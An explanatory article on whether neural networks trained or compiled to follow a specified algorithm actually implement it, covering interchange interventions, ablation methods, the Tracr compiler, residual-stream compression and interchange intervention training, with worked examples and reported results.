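# Whether networks trained to follow a specified algorithm actually implement it

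## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a trained network that produce some behaviour and try to state the algorithm those parts carry out. Usually nobody knows the algorithm beforehand, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors) determines the network's internals and leaves no description of them. In a smaller line of work, researchers write an algorithm first, then build or train a network that should follow it. Such a network can give correct answers but compute them differently, so implementing the algorithm has to mean more than getting the answers right.

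This matters because methods for reading networks need checking, and ordinary networks offer little to check them against. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to identify which parts of five language models were responsible for each of six tasks. The two methods' selections for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 (shared parts divided by all parts that either method selected). One method's selections for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56. The language models themselves provide no way to tell which selection is closer to the truth. In *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known algorithms, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note that earlier evaluations relied on answers worked out by hand, which takes a lot of work and may be unreliable. A network with a known algorithm gives the evaluator something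 to compare with. But if the network also has an unintended pathway, a method that correctly finds that pathway will score lower for it.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds further vectors to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

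$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets a weight, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (for instance, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If a transformer has to give the sum at the equals sign in "a + b + c =", attention heads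 must bring the three numbers to that position, since an MLP there has no access to other positions.

Because the contributions are added together, whatever an early component writes remains available to every later one. Researchers therefore draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one can feed into another. Li and Subramani count 234 such components in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B from Alibaba. A circuit is a set of components and connections in this graph that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour.

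### Two ways to add three numbers

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the task d = a + b + c as an illustration. One algorithm computes the partial sum p = a + b and then adds c. Another adds all three in one step. Each is a small causal model, meaning a list of variables with a rule for computing each from the others, but only the first has an intermediate variable, p. Both return the same d on every input, so a researcher cannot tell from a network's answers alone which algorithm it uses.

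To claim that a transformer follows the two-step version, one has to say where p is in the network. An alignment does this by assigning each variable of the specified algorithm to one or more components of the network. For example, it might assign p to a particular head in the first layer. The claim then implies what should happen when somebody interferes with that head.

The standard way to interfere is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the base, replacing the head's output with the saved value, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and compares the results. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the swap changes p = a + b from 3 to 9 and leaves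 c at 3, so the answer is 12. A network whose head holds a + b will also return 12. If the head holds the complete sum, the network returns 15, and if the output does not depend on the head, it returns 6, as it did before the swap.

A result of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each number in this source is three larger than its counterpart in the base, so a head that holds b + c gives 1 + 5 + 6, which is 12 again. A different source separates the candidates:

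| What the swapped head holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Output for base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

This is why the formal definition asks for agreement on every pair of inputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, state it for one variable V at a time. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm, $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\Pi(V)$ for the components aligned with V, and $\kappa$ for the rule that turns the network's raw output into an answer. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment when, for every base x and source x′,

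$$\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, x, x', V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{L}, x, x', \Pi(V))\big)$$

where IntInv is the output after the swap. With three digits from 0 to 9 there are a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger tasks researchers sample pairs and report the share that agree, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The one-step version has no intermediate variable, so no swap can contradict it, and every network that adds correctly satisfies it. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call a model of this kind trivial because it is always accurate and leaves the network a black box. The test can refute the two-step version, but it can support the one-step version only by failing to find a partial sum anywhere.

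Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then searched each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the complete sum. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, and only the complete sum at layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, but no non-trivial hypothesis fitted fully. They interpret this as the same layer representing different quantities for different inputs. So a network can add perfectly without cleanly following either textbook version, which makes a partial score hard to interpret. They ask whether an analysis that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

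### Taking components out

The interchange intervention is also called resample ablation, because it removes a component's normal contribution and substitutes one from another run. Two common but cruder ablations are mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset, and zero ablation, which replaces it with zeros.

Zeroing a component can give a different result from resampling or averaging its output. For example, a head might add 5 to the residual stream on every input, and a later layer might subtract it. The head carries no information about a, b or c. Resampling or averaging its output leaves the 5 in place, so the sums stay correct, but zeroing it makes every sum wrong by 5. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains more generally that, because all components share one residual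 stream, zeroing an irrelevant one can give later, relevant ones inputs outside the range they normally receive.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports criticisms that mean ablation can put a network into unnatural states, has unpredictable effects on performance, and removes variation the network may depend on. For example, if a head outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average may be 0.5, which is neither. The paper still defends the method because swaps between paired prompts miss whatever the two prompts have in common. If base and source always share the same c, the head that carries c will look irrelevant however much the answer depends on c.

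Ablation is also how researchers usually score a proposed circuit. They ablate everything outside it and check whether the network still performs the task, and to the extent that it does, the circuit is faithful. Gupta and colleagues describe faithfulness as weaker than the requirement that a circuit predict the effect of interventions, and the addition example bears them out: a circuit that contains the right heads will pass whether they hold a + b, b + c or something nobody has thought of. (Pîslar and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for interchange intervention accuracy, which is a different and more demanding measure.)

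The score is also sensitive to experimental choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about two people with the right name. Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters ablated nodes, not edges. The score also depended on whether the circuit distinguished token positions, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average. The paper concludes that the algorithm a circuit has to perform depends on how one ablates the rest of the model.

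### Four questions

Gupta and colleagues check two things before they accept that a trained network implements its circuit: that the aligned components respond to swaps as specified, and that the remaining components do not affect the output. It helps to separate out two more, and to ask of any such network:

1. Are its outputs right?
2. Do the aligned components respond to interventions as the specified algorithm says?
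3. Are all other components irrelevant, both singly and jointly?
4. At what grain does the match hold: a layer, a head, part of a head, or a direction in activation space?

A network trained to follow an algorithm may not even reproduce its outputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the InterpBench collection. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and only 8 new models passed the checks.

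A network can also get every output right and still fail a test of its aligned components. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a tiny example that computes "x and y", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first unit holds 0.45x + 0.05y and its second holds 0.05x + 0.5y. The output is true when the two add up to more than 1, which happens only when both inputs are true (1.05). The alignment matches the first unit to x and the second to y. If the base input is (true, false) and the second unit takes its value from the source input (false, true), both values in the algorithm are true, so it returns true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and returns false. The swap leaves out the 0.05 that each unit gets from the other input when both are true, and the network needs both of these contributions to exceed 1. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

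One problem outside the alignment is an extra pathway, a component that the alignment leaves out but that still affects the output. Suppose c should reach the final addition through one particular head, and the experimenters swap only the head that holds a + b. Every swap can produce the output the algorithm specifies even if a third head supplies half of c. Gupta and colleagues warn that interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond correctly to swaps on its aligned components, allows this because it never disturbs the other components. Researchers can check for extra pathways directly by measuring a component's node effect, the share of input pairs for which swapping that component changes the output.

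A backup route, meaning a redundant pathway that affects the output only when another component is disturbed, also gets past that check. For example, two spare heads might each carry a copy of a + b, and a later MLP might discard whichever copy differs from the rest. The answer then changes only when both heads are swapped together. Anders and Garriga-Alonso conjecture, but do not demonstrate, that training could produce this arrangement if it disturbs only one unaligned component at a time. For ordinary language models, Barez and colleagues cite redundant pathways as one reason circuits are rarely both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

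The alignment may also list too many components. If it assigns p to two heads but only one carries it, swapping both together still gives the specified answer every time, so the test doesn't reveal the idle head. Compilers leave a different kind of unused component. Tracr, which compiles short programs directly into transformer weights, produces models with most of their weights at zero. Gupta and colleagues point out that some components are still entirely zero even after a compression step meant to make the models more realistic. These components don't affect the computation, but a benchmark's designers have to decide whether to count them as part of the circuit.

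The result of a swap also depends on which part of the activation is swapped. Suppose two neurons in a head hold 2p − c and p + 2c, where p is a + b, and the next layer recovers the sum as 0.2 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. For base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's p with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping the first neuron gives 7.8 and swapping the second gives 13.2, so neither holds p. But p lies along a direction in the plane of the two neurons, and swapping the activation along only that direction changes their values from (3, 9) to (15, 15), from which the next layer computes 12. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes the related point that a failed swap counts against one alignment, and another may still succeed.

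Findings at one level of detail may not hold at another. Under one of Li and Subramani's two methods, a median of 88.6% of the attention heads and MLP layers selected for a single example also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. For circuits built from individual neurons, the figure was 3.9%. However, the circuits of heads and MLP layers were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, whereas removing a neuron circuit harmed its own task far more than other tasks.

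Swapping a whole layer's state between inputs cannot show whether the layer has added a and b or only carries them separately, because the output is the same in both cases for every pair of inputs. A finer swap can expose the difference. If a researcher finds a alone in the layer and replaces it with 4, leaving b = 2 and c = 3 unchanged, the network outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Without that check, the researcher may attribute to the network an addition that happens only in the alignment between network and algorithm. The formal theory permits this because an abstraction map, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines as a function from states of the network to states of the algorithm, can itself include computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which approaches implementation from the philosophy of computation, cautions that looser constraints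 on the mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

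## Tracr: an algorithm compiled directly into weights

If researchers choose a network's weights themselves instead of training it, they know which component holds each variable. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of weights by building a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a standard transformer that carries it out. The program must be written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed in *Thinking Like Transformers* so that its operations correspond to things a transformer can do.

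### RASP

A RASP program works on whole sequences, starting from the input tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on). Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `tokens == "x"` turns the input "xacx" into 1, 0, 0, 1.

Two operations move information between positions. `select` compares every position with every other and produces a square table of true and false values. `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions that each position selected. In an attention head, `select` corresponds to the attention pattern and `aggregate` to the averaging. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position selected. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

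Lindner and colleagues use this program, frac_prevs, as their main example:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At each position it returns the share of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

A RASP program doesn't specify a transformer's weights. Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, and then trained transformers. One of their programs counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. They trained a two-layer transformer on this task, penalising both wrong answers and attention patterns that differed from the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy on test inputs, and its attention patterns resembled the program's selections. But this training doesn't directly constrain the MLPs, and a matching attention pattern doesn't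 establish what information a head passes on. Tracr instead sets all the weights by compiling the program, without gradient descent.

### From program to weights

Tracr first turns the program into a graph. The tokens and indices are at one end, the output is at the other, and each operation in between is a node.

It then lists the values each variable can take. The user has to supply a vocabulary and a maximum input length, so these lists are finite. For is_x, the list is 0 and 1. Some lists include values that never occur in practice, which take up space but do no harm.

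Tracr needs the lists to encode the variables. A categorical variable gets one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot vector). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which stores its value. In frac_prevs, the tokens and indices are categorical. The variable is_x is numerical because the head has to average it, and the average of two different one-hot vectors doesn't represent any value.

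Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs. If the input and output are both categorical, the MLP is a lookup table. If both are numerical, it is a piecewise linear approximation, which Tracr fits around the values known to be possible. The MLP for is_x would need only one hidden unit, which would read the dimension for "x" and write the same number to the dimension for is_x.

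A `select` and its `aggregate` become one head. The selection goes into the matrix $W_{QK}$, which scores how strongly each position attends to each other position, and the averaging goes into $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head copies and where it writes it. Tracr begins with a matrix $\tilde{W}_{QK}$ that scores selected pairs 1 and all other pairs 0, and then computes

$$W_{QK} = T^{-1}\big(\tilde{W}_{QK} + W_{\text{start}}\big)$$

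Here $W_{\text{start}}$ gives a score of 1/2 or 1 to a special token at the beginning of every input, and $T^{-1}$ is a scaling factor, 100 by default. The scaling is necessary because the softmax function, which converts scores to attention weights, never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes the unwanted weights negligible.

Tracr then assigns the components to layers, using the longest path from the input to each node as a guide, so that every variable is computed before another component uses it. The MLP for is_x has to come before the attention head for frac_prevs. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention and ending with an MLP, so the finished model has four layers: an attention layer that does nothing, the MLP for is_x, the head for frac_prevs, and an MLP that does nothing.

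Finally, Tracr joins all the variables' dimensions into one residual stream and writes out the matrices. Until this step, it works in an intermediate language, Craft, in which every dimension has a label such as "is_x". According to DeepMind's documentation, the compiler computes the weights directly, without gradient descent.

On the input "xacx", the finished model computes the following:

| | start token | x | a | c | x |
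|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is_x, from the MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indices the head selects | none | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| frac_prevs, from the head | not used | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the column for "a", the scores are 1 for the first "x", 1 for "a" itself, 0 for the two later tokens and 1/2 for the start token. After scaling, they are 100, 100, 0, 0 and 50. The softmax gives the first "x" and "a" a weight of almost exactly 1/2 each, and the start token about $10^{-22}$. The head averages the values of those two tokens, 1 and 0, and writes 1/2.

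### What "correct by construction" covers

Interchange interventions can test this model only on a sample of cases, but inspecting its weights settles how it behaves in all of them. Suppose a researcher replaces the MLP's output on "xacx" with its output on "axxc". In the program, is_x becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, and the answers become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network's answers must be the same (up to the tiny softmax error), because the head takes its values from the is_x dimension, nothing else writes there, and the network has no extra or backup pathway. The match also holds for individual dimensions, not just layers, because the dimensions that hold each variable are known.

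The guarantee holds only for the vocabulary and input length the user specified, and only if Tracr compiles the program correctly. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated RASP programs at random and found that Tracr fails on some valid ones. It also miscompiles certain programs that aggregate over more than one selected position, which they had to filter out with Tracr's own validator.

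The guarantee also applies to the program as compiled, which may differ from the one a reader has in mind. Weiss and colleagues compute the length of an input by taking a variable that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, averaging it over all positions, and taking the reciprocal. Tracr can also produce models with causal attention, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions. In these models, the same code returns the number of tokens up to and including the current position, so only the last position gets the full length.

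Some RASP programs need rewriting before Tracr will accept them. RASP lets a programmer join two selections with "or", but an attention head has no good way of doing this. If it adds the scores of the two selections, a pair of positions that meets both conditions gets 2 and a pair that meets only one gets 1. After scaling, the pairs with 2 take practically all the attention, even though "or" should select both kinds of pair. Weiss and colleagues use such an "or" to sort sequences that contain duplicates. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the index to each value, so no two values are equal. Their compiled model sorts correctly, but it should be checked against their modified algorithm, not the original. They compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper, so the restriction seems to matter little in practice.

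Some interpretability results are hard to grade even with a perfect map of the variables. In frac_prevs, is_x carries the same information as the input dimension for the token "x". A probe (a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations) could therefore detect "this token is x" before the MLP has computed is_x. The probe's result would correctly show that the information is present, but it would be wrong to conclude that the program's variable was already there.

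### What the compiler adds

The three lines of frac_prevs contain no start token, but the model can't run without one. In RASP, a position may select nothing. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head with no selected positions would spread its attention evenly over all positions, as if it had selected them all. DeepMind gives this as the reason for the start token, which receives the attention when a position selects nothing. In frac_prevs every position selects at least itself, so the model has the token only because the compiler always requires it.

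The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input. These include a dimension for the start token and one that is always 1, which MLPs can use as a constant. The other two hold variables that the program computes. Tracr reserves every variable's dimensions in all layers, including those before the variable exists or after its last use. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this is inefficient and that real models probably reuse dimensions.

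Some of the additions take part in the computation. Another of their programs, `sort_unique`, sorts distinct numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one. This count, `target_pos`, is the position where the number belongs. The program computes it with `selector_width`, which Tracr implements as a head followed by an MLP. In the input 3, 1, 2, the token 3 has two smaller numbers, so the head attends equally to those two and to the start token. The start token contributes a value of 1 and the others contribute 0, so the head writes 1/3, and the MLP computes 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. The answer depends on the intermediate result 1/3, but no variable in the program corresponds to it. Whoever writes the alignment has to decide whether `target_pos` belongs to the head, to the MLP or to both.

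Half the layers of the frac_prevs model do nothing, so an interpretability method gets them right if it identifies them as having no effect. The variables also line up exactly with individual dimensions of the residual stream, so a method could succeed by examining one dimension at a time, which may not work on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the dimensions to remove that advantage. They regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, not a full validation.

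### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the models into fewer dimensions to make them more realistic. They were also interested in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

They trained a single matrix $W$, with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $D$ is the original size of the residual stream and $d$ the smaller one. Whenever a layer writes to the stream, $W$ compresses its output from $D$ dimensions to $d$. Whenever a layer reads from the stream, the transpose of $W$ expands the contents back to $D$. All layers share the same $W$, and all the compiled weights stay frozen. Training minimises the average over inputs of two terms:

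$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(W,x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}(W,x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}(W,x) = \sum_{i}\big(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

The first term compares the compressed model's final output with the original's, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The second compares the output of each layer, $h_i$ in the original model and $\hat{h}_{W,i}$ in the compressed one, to keep the intermediate computation the same. The two terms had equal weight, and other weightings gave similar results. Each run had 300,000 training steps and took one to four hours on two processor cores.

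For frac_prevs, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but below 6 the model got worse. A version with 8 dimensions seems to have kept the variables this program needs. The input "x", is_x and frac_prevs mostly had their own dimensions. The tokens "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, since the task never needs to tell them apart. The indices overlapped, which works because only one is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that ignores the task, did not keep the necessary variables in this way.

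For sort_unique, however, the compressed model's layer outputs did not match the original's, even though it sorted with almost perfect accuracy. The average cosine similarity between the two models' outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to target_pos. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, so that position 2 out of four is (0, 0, 1, 0), whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a number along a single dimension.

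Whether this model still implements sort_unique depends on what the specification is taken to include. The model fails if the encoding is part of the specification, but it may well pass if the network only has to compute each token's target position and then move the token there. Cosine similarity can't show whether it does this, because it compares activations without changing them. Testing it would require swapping target_pos between inputs, using an alignment that allows for the new encoding. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth after compression. They had frozen every compiled weight and penalised differences at every layer, which suggests that training with fewer constraints could change the computation further.

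Gupta and colleagues object that compression also leaves the all-zero components in place. This happens because a frozen layer with only zero weights outputs zeros, and $W$ maps zeros to zeros. The compressed frac_prevs model has a smaller residual stream but still has two layers that do nothing.

### How different the weights are from trained ones

Gupta and colleagues measured the difference for frac_prevs using histograms of the weights in the first MLP's output matrix. They compared a "natural" model, trained only to give the right answers, with the Tracr model and with models trained with IIT (interchange intervention training) and SIIT, its strict version. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence measured against the natural model was 6.87 for Tracr, 0.16 for SIIT and 0.12 for IIT.

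The way the compiler works explains the Tracr figure. The first MLP computes is_x but writes to only one dimension, so the weights leading to all the other dimensions are zero. Gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero.

The comparison covers one matrix in models of one task. The histogram also ignores where each weight is in the matrix, so shuffling the weights would ruin the model without changing the histogram. A low divergence therefore shows that the weights have realistic sizes, but not which algorithm they carry out. IIT's divergence from natural training is slightly lower than SIIT's (0.12 versus 0.16), although Gupta and colleagues used ablations to find unintended pathways in the IIT models. They consider the difference in divergence too small to support any substantial claim.

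Thurnherr and Riesen took advantage of how regular compiled weights are. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each one with Tracr, trained a transformer to translate the weights back into the program, and tested it on 1,000 further programs. They say in their summary that the decompiler reproduces more than 30% of programs exactly and that more than 70% of its programs are functionally equivalent to the original, giving the same outputs for the same inputs. These figures come from different tests. In one, the decompiler predicted each piece of the program given the correct preceding pieces, while in the other it had to continue from its own earlier output, as it would in use.

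| Share of test programs | Given the correct program so far | Working from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | about 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without error | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

The second column is the fairer measure, so the figures to remember are 26% and 73%.

The 26% figure probably understates how much the decompiler can recover from the weights. In one case it wrote "x if x > 0, else 0" where the original program had the absolute value of x. Because x was a count and never negative, both versions produce the same lookup table, and no decompiler could tell from that table which one the programmer had written.

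The 73% is harder to interpret because a functionally equivalent answer may describe different intermediate steps. Different programs often compute the same function. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% were textual duplicates.

Neither figure is strong evidence about trained networks. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are very sparse while trained ones are dense, and that their decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiles. Bakalova and her colleagues (2026) report progress on trained models in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, where they rewrote small transformers as readable programs in a dialect of RASP. The transformers had learned simple algorithmic and formal-language tasks and still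 worked on inputs longer than those in training.

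## Interchange intervention training and the components it leaves free

Ordinary training gives realistic weights but rewards only correct answers. In interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers write an algorithm and choose which network components should hold each of its variables. They then train the network both to answer correctly and to match the algorithm's output under swaps, where chosen components take their activations from another input and the corresponding variables take their values from that same input.

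### One training step

In the earlier network that adds three numbers, a researcher might want a particular head to hold a + b. For base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 6, 8), the algorithm returns 13 after the swap. If the head holds b + c instead, the network returns 15, and the training step adjusts the weights to bring that output closer to 13.

Summed over pairs of inputs, with $\theta$ for the network's weights and the other symbols as before, the loss for a variable V is

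$$J_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, x, x', V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{L}_\theta, x, x', \Pi(V)\big)\Big)$$

The rule $\kappa$, which turns raw outputs into answers, does not appear here because the loss function works on the raw outputs directly. Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy in their experiments. *CAuSE* (2025), which trains natural-language explanations of classifiers, uses the KL divergence between the two outputs after the swap.

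When x and x′ are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the full sum already includes the network's ordinary behaviour. But randomly drawn pairs seldom contain the same input twice, and researchers also add an ordinary training loss.

The gradient flows backwards from the output of the base run and splits at the swapped component. One part continues into the source run, which produced the swapped value, and the other continues through the rest of the base run. Weights below the swap therefore receive gradients from both runs. In the addition example, the source run's gradient pushes the head towards holding a + b, while the base run's gradient pushes the other components towards supplying c without adding anything that would spoil the sum. IIT therefore trains the components outside the alignment, although it never swaps them.

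The small "x and y" network described earlier answered every input correctly but failed 6 of its 32 possible swaps. Geiger and colleagues trained it for a single step on one of the failures, where the two units held 0.45 and 0.5, a combination that no real input produces. The step raised the two main weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and slightly changed the output weights and the threshold. All 32 swaps then gave the right answer. Each unit still has a weight of 0.05 on the input it isn't supposed to depend on, but this contamination is now too small to change an answer.

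### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss for a pair is never negative, so a sum of zero means that every pair has a loss of zero. They assume that a pair's loss is zero only when the two answers agree. The answers therefore agree on every pair, which is the definition of causal abstraction given earlier.

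The converse doesn't hold, since the repaired "x and y" network passes every swap while its loss is still above zero. This is convenient because losses like cross-entropy reach zero only if the network gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. In practice, researchers stop training at a loss above zero and report the IIA, so the theorem describes a limit that trained networks approach.

Even at zero loss, the guarantee covers only the chosen alignment and the pairs included in the loss. In an experiment on sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs of examples. They trained on a million of these, made by drawing 50,000 bases and 20 sources for each, and reused the same million in every epoch. They also tried to ensure that 10 of the 20 sources would change the algorithm's answer. This was sensible because a network that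 ignores the aligned component will pass any swap that shouldn't change the answer.

The guarantee also covers only one variable at a time. The definition marginalises the algorithm's other intermediate variables, meaning that the algorithm computes them from the base input as usual. If an algorithm has four variables, the researcher adds up four losses, none of which tests what happens when two variables take values from two different sources. The guarantee does not extend to arbitrary values either. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that interchange interventions are a special case of interventions, because they only set components to values that some actual input produces. Zeroing a component, or replacing its output with an average, may set it to a value that no input produces.

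The choice of variable can make a large difference to the score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a post-training method meant to concentrate a behaviour into a smaller circuit, and uses IIA to check the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small before and after. Swapping the variable closest to the output gave a score of 0.995 for both the original and condensed models. Swapping an intermediate variable gave 0.645 for the original and 0.930 for the condensed model. With only the first test, the two models would have seemed to match the algorithm equally well.

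*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the measure for using only the algorithm's output after the swap and ignoring its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. The "x and y" network is a mild example, as its perfect score doesn't reflect the two stray weights.

### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three tasks whose training and test data differed systematically. They compared it with ordinary training and with multi-task training, in which a small classifier has to read each variable from the components that should hold it. On two of the tasks they also tried data augmentation, which makes new training inputs by recombining old ones and uses the algorithm to label them.

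The first task uses four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. Certain digits never appear in certain positions during training. For example, the top right never contains a 1, 2 or 3. The network is ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and the alignment divides an early layer into quadrants, one for each digit.

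| Training method | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| IIT, swaps within a position only | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

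The last row shows plain IIT, where a top-right quadrant can only replace another top-right quadrant. It had the highest IIA on the training data but was useless on the test data. The successful version also allowed swaps between positions, so the network could be trained on a representation of a 2 in the top right taken from an image that had a 2 in the bottom left. Data augmentation has much the same effect because it moves the images themselves, which probably explains why it came so close to IIT.

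The ordinary network reached 88.80% without being trained to respond to swaps. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolutions, the local operations that image networks use, which keep information from each part of the image in the corresponding part of the layer. Swapping a quadrant of an early layer is therefore much like swapping a quarter of the image. Aligning the variables with later layers didn't work, so the experiment is better evidence about how the network generalises than about whether training can put a variable wherever the researcher wants it.

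In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network reads a command and a grid of objects and produces a sequence of actions. The algorithm extracts the target's size, colour and shape, finds the target, and works out the horizontal and vertical distances to it. Geiger and colleagues assigned these five variables to slices of the network's internal vectors. For instance, a 75-number vector for the noun was cut into three slices of 25. The results, averaged over three runs, are the shares of action sequences that matched exactly:

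| Test condition | Ordinary | Multi-task | IIT | IIT and multi-task | IIA of IIT and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour and shape combination | 55.98% | 76.91% | 74.12% | 80.37% | 70.73% |
| New size and shape combination | 41.67% | 39.46% | 65.65% | 74.84% | 75.34% |
| New direction | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 14.72% | 11.79% |
| Longer action sequences | 5.72% | 9.05% | 10.20% | 25.82% | 8.49% |

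IIT with multi-task training did best in every condition, but in the last two the network failed about 90% of swaps, so it can't be said to implement the algorithm there. Performance also depended substantially on which vectors the researchers assigned to which variables and how they paired the inputs.

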